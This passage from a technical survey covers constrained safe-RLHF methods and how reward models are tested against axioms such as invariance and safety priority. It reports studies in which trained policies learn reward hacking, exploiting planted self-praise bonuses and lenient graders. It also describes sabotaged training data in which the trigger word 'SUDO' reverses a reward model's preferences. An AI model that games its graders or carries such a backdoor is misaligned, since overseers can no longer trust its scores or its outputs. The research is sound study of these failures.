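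The other change is to the cost model, a Llama 2 classifier trained on 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so harmless answers can do little to offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can push harmless responses above zero, because *k* responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels. That doesn't match the loss printed by Dai and colleagues, in which every comparison has two labels, so labels always outnumber comparisons. Pandit and colleagues' other complaint, that the older model reacts to alarming words, has better support, since that model gave a high cost to an answer that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith.

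People compared the new policy with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. They rated the new policy more harmless on 677 prompts and less harmless on 455, and more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new policy gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF's gave 22, but the answers were classified using the new cost model, and only the new policy was trained against that model.

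### Constraints without separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) train only two models in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They first train a policy π_h on the helpfulness comparisons with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model. They then train a second policy π on the harm comparisons.

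The method relies on the formula for the ideal policy. If π_h is ideal for the reward r, and π is ideal for r − λc, dividing one by the other cancels both the reward and the starting model. Only the cost remains:

$$c(A)-c(B)=\frac{1}{\beta\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_h(A)}{\pi(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi_h(B)}{\pi(B)}\right]$$

Suppose β and λ are both 1, and the odds of producing A rather than B are 7.4 times lower under π than under π_h. The implied cost gap is ln 7.4, or about 2, so annotators should call A the more harmful response about 88% of the time. Training adjusts π until these predictions fit the labels, then updates λ and repeats.

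Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one and how far it can exceed the limit. The proofs assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true, bounded reward and cost. The algorithm takes the best-fitting policy at every step, which real training only approximates. The bounds also depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible prompts and responses. A second version removes this dependence by collecting new comparisons where the data are sparse.

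The method outperformed SACPO in experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. SACPO is an earlier two-model method that needs the right multiplier in advance. The method did about as well as P-SACPO, a SACPO variant with no theoretical guarantees.

### Comparing whole distributions of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with averages through RAD, a method based on first-order stochastic dominance. When each policy's responses are sorted from least to most harmful, the new policy is better in this sense if its response at every point in the order is no more harmful than the starting model's.

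The constraint they train with is weaker. If Q_π(q) and Q₀(q) are the costs at position *q* for the new policy and the starting model, it requires

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_0(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

This adds up the improvements and ignores the places where the new policy is worse. Suppose every response of the starting model has a cost of 0, and the new policy again has 90% of its responses at −1 and 10% at 5. The improvements add up to 0.9, so the policy passes with κ = 0.5, even though the cost of its worst tenth has risen from 0 to 5.

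RAD's test is even easier to satisfy than a constraint on the average. The average cost falls by the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any policy that lowers it by κ must have improvements of at least κ and therefore passes RAD's test. The policy in the example also passes, but it lowers the average by only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5. To enforce dominance, a developer would have to require the deteriorations to be zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* acknowledges that its guarantee depends on this, and reports that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

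RAD becomes more useful when it gives the worst responses extra weight. If only the worst 10% of responses count, the policy in the example shows no improvement and fails. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the BeaverTails data with seven weightings, three times each. They used their cost model to judge safety on ordinary test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to compare responses on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

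| Constraint | Safe responses | HarmBench: safer than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, only the worst responses | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as one would expect from the form of its constraint. The version that counts only the worst responses was the safest on ordinary prompts but less helpful than Safe RLHF. The version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so it is the best evidence for the method.

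### Setting the multiplier after training

A developer who changes the limit in Safe RLHF has to retrain the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find the multiplier λ, then samples several responses to each user's prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

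For a fixed λ, the ideal policy is the ideal RLHF policy with r − λc as its reward. Its average cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that just meets the limit. Suppose β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give a helpful but harmful answer (r = 1, c = 1) or a refusal (r = 0, c = −1). Under the ideal policy, the odds of the harmful answer are e^(1 − 2λ). An average cost limit of 0 gives λ = 0.5, and a limit of −0.8, which allows only 10% harmful answers, gives λ ≈ 1.6.

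By the same derivation, once the multiplier has settled, the ideal constrained policy in Safe RLHF is the one a developer would get from a fixed weighted sum with the right weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and found none as good as their changing multiplier. The multiplier's advantage must therefore come from finding a good weight or from how training proceeds.

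The LARA paper calls its constraint exact for methods that choose among complete responses and a heuristic for methods that steer each word. Even for complete responses, "exact" is too strong, because picking the best of several samples doesn't reproduce the ideal policy. If a harmful response scores 1 lower than an equally common harmless one, the ideal policy with β = 1 produces the harmful response 27% of the time, while picking the best of four samples produces it about 6% of the time.

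A theorem also bounds how many samples the search for λ needs, but the bound is too loose to use. Suppose rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the search covers multipliers from 0 to 1, and β = 1. Under the bound, the developer would have to sample about 240 million responses to each prompt to get just one of the error terms down to 0.1.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. With Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, multipliers smaller than the calculated one (0.6 for Llama) broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, LARA balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other method that left the model unchanged, though Safe RLHF did better.

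Those results come from published reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its scores hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement of quality, and its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published models. But the published models learned from the same kind of annotations as LARA's own cost model, which would also make them more responsive to changes in λ.

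### Scores and actual harm

Words such as "certifiable" and "provably" in these titles refer to theorems about an ideal optimum or an idealised algorithm. Only HC-RLHF tests the policy a developer is about to release, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability. All the guarantees concern the cost model's scores.

Those scores are often wrong. Safe RLHF's final cost model correctly classified 85.8% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues had experts check 1,000 responses from their policy. Their cost model accepted 898 as safe, but the experts judged 56 of those unsafe. A policy could therefore meet a strict limit on such scores and still produce harmful responses that the cost model rates as safe. HC-RLHF's safety test can't detect this, because it uses the same cost model that guided training. If people labelled the held-out responses instead, the same statistical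 method would bound the share of responses that people consider harmful.

The cost limit may not mean much in HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA, because they fit their cost models to comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point. Without those labels, a limit of 0 doesn't mark a boundary between safe and harmful. RAD partly avoids this problem by comparing the policy with its starting model, since adding the same constant to every cost shifts both equally.

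Learning from comparisons can also distort the estimated average cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies robots and other agents, for which one accident often leads to more. True costs then have a long tail of very bad outcomes, but a Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a symmetric spread. Suppose the harmful tenth of responses in the running example costs 20, but the model has learned 5. The model still ranks every response correctly, but it puts the average cost at −0.4 when the true average is 1.1, so the policy appears to meet a limit that it breaks. Li, Ruan and Geng change the loss so that it pushes the learned cost of unsafe behaviour well above zero, not just past it. They prove that this makes the learned tail heavier, but not that it makes the tail the right size, which depends on a margin the developer sets.

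### Constraints or strict priority

Shakerinava and colleagues compare strict priority for safety with a limit on risk, using an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. Under strict priority or a limit of zero, the agent takes the long way round. With a penalty or a looser limit, it may cut through the region to save time. If every route carries some risk, a limit of zero leaves no acceptable policy, while strict priority still selects the least risky one.

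Under a constraint, the best policy may also have to randomise its actions, and it may depend on the agent's starting state, which for a chatbot is the user's prompt.

Suppose a developer allows at most 5% of responses to be harmful. On hard prompts, any answer does harm 20% of the time. On easy prompts, a detailed answer does harm 4% of the time and a cautious one never does. If 5% of prompts are hard, the policy can answer every easy prompt in detail, for a total harm rate of 4.8%. If 20% are hard, harm on those prompts alone accounts for four of the five percentage points, and the best policy gives detailed answers to only 31% of easy prompts, chosen at random. The answer a user gets to an easy prompt therefore depends on how many hard prompts other people send. If avoiding harm had strict priority, the policy would give the cautious answer to every easy prompt in both cases.

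Randomising is a minor drawback for a language model, which samples its words anyway. The dependence on other users' prompts is more troubling, because the mix of prompts can change after release. A developer could set a separate limit for each kind of prompt, but would then have to train more multipliers.

The main argument for constraints is that they allow trade-offs. In the example, strict priority gives up every detailed answer to an easy prompt to avoid a 4% risk, which may be right for instructions on handling explosives but seems excessive for advice on a mild headache. Constraints also have workable algorithms. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and one adjustable number to ordinary training, and researchers have used it on models with billions of parameters. Shakerinava and colleagues propose no algorithm and describe lexicographic optimisation as still challenging.

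Constraining the policy requires the developer to choose a limit on harm. Training doesn't reward further reductions below that limit, so with a limit of 5%, a policy that does harm 4.9% of the time counts as no worse than one that does none. A limit on a cost score is even harder to justify. Dai and colleagues tightened theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round, but no one could have known what share of responses would be harmful at an average of −3 without labelling some.

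## Testing whether a reward model obeys its axioms

Most of the methods described so far only encourage an axiom or enforce it on a list of comparisons, so a developer has to measure how often the finished reward model breaks it on new inputs. Even a reward that obeys an axiom by construction needs testing, because its attribute scores may be wrong.

### From an axiom to test pairs

An axiom determines how the reward should change when a response changes in a known way, so we can test a reward model against the axiom even though nobody knows the correct reward for the response. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

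| Axiom | Test pair | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A response, and the same response with a factual error added | The error doesn't raise the reward |
| Lexicographic priority for safety | A plain refusal, and a detailed harmful answer | The refusal gets the higher reward |
| Invariance | A response, and a rewording with the same meaning | The rewards are equal |
| Pareto optimality | Two responses that every voter ranks the same way | The reward ranks them that way too |

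It is hard to test whether a reward model gives equal rewards to equivalent responses, because few changes are completely neutral. Putting a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning, but a reader could reasonably mark it down for style. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, therefore usually apply the same change to both responses in a pair and check whether the ranking stays the same. This test misses cases where both rewards drop equally. Those cases still matter in training, because a policy can get a higher reward just by leaving out the quotation marks.

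The right test also depends on what a scorer measures. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise one for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used a language model to read each scorer's description and write suitable tests. One test for a toxicity scorer adds an insult without swear words to a neutral text and requires that the toxicity score not fall. Other language models then checked whether the type of test suited the scorer, whether the new text made the intended change, and whether the expected result applied to it. Only 57% of the potential test cases passed all three checks, so a developer who skips these checks may blame the scorer for errors in the tests.

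After these checks, 77 groups of tests remained for five scorers, and 31 of them showed at least one fault. That count is weak evidence of real faults, because if each case had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of groups with ten cases would show a fault. Better evidence comes from 11 language models that judged whether text was faithful to a source. Ranking them by pass rate gave an order similar to the one from human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for an older set of fixed tests.

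### How much a clean result proves

If a reward model violates an axiom on a share *p* of pairs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, the largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no violations is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The earlier bound of about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, assumes 3,000 independent tests with no violations. A single violation raises it to 0.16%. Ten rewordings of each of 300 prompts may not be independent tests. If the model treats all ten rewordings of a prompt alike, the auditor has only 300 independent results, and the bound with no violations is 1%.

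The bound also covers only inputs like those tested, so finding no violations on ordinary customer questions doesn't show whether the reward model obeys its axioms on jailbreaks. The auditor has to keep the test prompts out of the training data.

### Audits with harmless rewrites

Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to response pairs from RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. Seven score each response separately and three compare two responses directly. The table shows how often one model of each kind preferred the better response before and after a change, where guessing would give 50%.

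| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless user name added | 92% → 90% | 93% → 93% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 91% → 84% | 92% → 88% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Correct code labelled "bad", wrong code "good" | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

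With the misleading labels, eight of the ten models did worse than guessing. Of the seven models that score responses separately, the one most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. Accuracy on a standard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which model is most robust.

Changing the input can also lower a reward model's confidence in the better response without reversing its preference. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response before and after ten changes. Five added noise to the prompt, such as typos, and five altered the style or language of the responses. If a change had no systematic effect, each difference in probability would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The researchers therefore flipped the signs at random many times and counted how often the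 average drop was at least as large as the one observed. Testing 26 models on ten changes requires 260 tests. At a 5% error rate, about 13 of these would be false alarms if no change had any effect, so the paper also proposes a correction for multiple tests.

On chat questions, 22 of the 26 models lost a significant amount of confidence after at least one change. Fifteen did so after both prompt changes and response changes, and seven only after response changes. (The paper's text puts the number that failed on both kinds at 21, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Translating the responses affected 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms affected 20.

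The test counts only losses of confidence, but an invariant reward model should not gain confidence either. Adding headings and lists to the responses raised the confidence of one version of Skywork-Reward by about half a standard deviation, a larger shift than most of the losses the audit flagged.

### Margin changes and preference flips

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, combine both kinds of failure in one number. They take a pair from the training data, rewrite the better response *K* times without changing its content, and leave the worse one alone. The rewrites target length, formatting, verbosity and tone. If *m* is the original reward margin between the two responses and m_k the margin after rewrite *k*, the sensitivity is

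$$s = \frac1K\sum_k |m-m_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac1K\sum_k \mathbf 1[m_k<0]$$

The first term is the average change in the margin. The second is the share of rewrites that leave the worse response ahead, multiplied by a penalty μ.

For example, suppose the better response gets a reward of 2.0 and the worse one 1.2, a margin of 0.8. Removing the better response's headings lowers its reward to 1.0 and the margin to −0.2. Cutting a redundant summary instead lowers its reward to 1.7 and the margin to 0.5. The margin changes by 0.65 on average, and one of the two rewrites flips the preference, so with μ = 1 the sensitivity is 1.15.

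As written, the second term also counts pairs that the model ranked wrongly before the rewrite. If the margin is −0.5 before and after every rewrite, the model is invariant, but its sensitivity is μ. An auditor should count only rewrites that change the margin's sign.

DynaCF gives sensitive pairs less weight during training, and its results show that sensitivity measurements quickly go out of date. With a 4-billion-parameter model, using sensitivities computed once before training lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%.

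The rewrites also need checking. For ordinary text, DynaCF requires at least 55% of the words to overlap. Deleting "not" from "do not take more than four tablets a day" would pass that check, since eight of the nine words remain. The rules for mathematics and code are stricter and require the rewrite to keep every number.

### Consistency of language-model judges

A language model that compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a reward model that gives each response a number. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a non-transitivity ratio, the share of groups of responses on which the judge's verdicts conflict. Conflicts include both these cycles and inconsistent ties, as when A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three, so even a ratio of 10% is far from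 reassuring.

*TrustJudge* also covers judges that contradict their own scores, for example by giving A a 4 and B a 3 but choosing B in a direct comparison. A developer who trains a reward on a judge's comparisons and tests it against the same judge's scores could then get opposite answers.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were less transitive when the models it compared were close in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning step by step made pairwise judges more accurate but less transitive, so the two properties need separate tests. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) separates consistency within one run from variation between runs, since a judge can produce a perfectly transitive ranking on every run but a different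 ranking each time. Neither test checks what the judge bases its preferences on, so a judge that always prefers the longer response would pass both.

### Searching for violations

Random tests estimate how common violations are, but they easily miss rare ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a more deliberate search, which identifies the words that influence the reward most, uses GPT-4o to rephrase only those words, and repeats this until the reward model reverses its preference. A second method adds a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. This test is less clean because a false warning arguably makes a response worse.

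In the third case, somebody has sabotaged the reward model's training data so that a single word in the prompt, such as "SUDO", reverses the model's preferences. Ordinary prompts would almost never contain the word, so 3,000 clean tests would not reveal the sabotage.

One confirmed violation disproves a claim that the axiom always holds. A search that finds no violations doesn't bound the violation rate, since a better search might find some. Only a formal proof can show that the axiom holds for every input, and the proofs described earlier work for small combiners but not for models that read text.

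### What policy training does to a reward that passed

Training a policy searches for responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model that overrates one response in a thousand, scoring it above every normal response, has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If a developer then uses this model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the pick will be an overrated one 6% of the time. With 1,000 responses, that rises to 63%.

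In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated invariance by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with four such features on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bonus but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

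Training a policy can also expose flaws that nobody planted. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same test responses. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. The opposite trends are better evidence of a flaw than the size of the gap, because a constant difference in leniency could produce a gap but couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

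Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate grader errors from gaps in the rubric. Among criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied, they measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With a more accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Part of the rise may not come from the policy exploiting the grader, since random grader errors make up more of the newly credited criteria once real improvement slows. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench.

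Accurate grading against the rubrics did not ensure that the panel would prefer the trained policy's answers without them. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the better grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete but lowered their scores on a seven-point scale by 0.85 points for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

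A developer can detect some of these incentives before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on criteria of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers had edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. That is about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, which was about 1 point.

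Audits can predict some of the damage that noise does to trained policies. Zang and colleagues trained policies on ten of their audited reward models, with and without noisy prompts and varied response styles. Reward models that did worse in the audit produced policies that were harmed more by the noise, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The researchers picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, so the correlation is probably stronger than it would be among typical models.

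The training reward can't reveal such damage, because training raises it whether or not the answers improve. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore evaluates the trained system with two judges that are not given the rubric.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads a programmer to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that with a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters. Comparing several tests can still narrow down the cause.

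| Likely fault | Pattern in the tests |
|---|---|
| Wrong attribute score | The reward obeys the axiom, but people or stronger graders reject the scores it received |
| Wrong axiom | The scores are accurate and the reward obeys the axiom, but people prefer the response with the lower reward |
| Axiom enforced only on the training sample | Violations are rare on training pairs and common on new ones |
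| Two axioms in conflict | Reducing violations of one axiom increases violations of the other |

The results with GPT-4o-mini as the grader fit the first row. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 53,000 criteria that the grader had wrongly credited across all their training runs. In 36%, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it gave credit for content that was only related to the criterion. Stricter axioms for the combiner wouldn't correct any of these errors.

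With the more accurate grader, the main fault was in the requirements, which hardly penalised padding or falsehoods. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates another such fault, the rule that every satisfied criterion adds a fixed amount to the score. When the researchers kept the criteria's wording but gave credit only when every criterion in a group was met, the policy recovered about a third of the loss on the separate medical criteria.

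Reward models trained on a narrow sample often rely on its incidental features. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so a model that has learned to prefer boxes looks accurate until somebody swaps the formats. But an axiom enforced on a sample sometimes carries over to other inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced its average accuracy loss on chat questions from 15.3 to 7.9 points across all the changes they tested. Only tests on new kinds of changes can show whether a model applies the axiom beyond its training sample or relies on that sample's incidental features.

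A developer can look for conflicts between axioms before testing any model. Suppose response A mentions a side effect that B omits, so completeness requires A to beat B. Response C is a shorter paraphrase of B, so invariance requires B and C to tie. If a rule for conciseness also requires C to beat A, the three requirements are

$$r(A) > r(B) = r(C) > r(A)$$

No reward function satisfies all three, so every model will fail at least one test, and the developer has to decide which requirement to drop. If the list contains no such loop but every trained model still fails, the class of models may be too narrow. For linear rewards, the linear program described by Ge and colleagues can check whether any weights satisfy all the strict preferences on the list.
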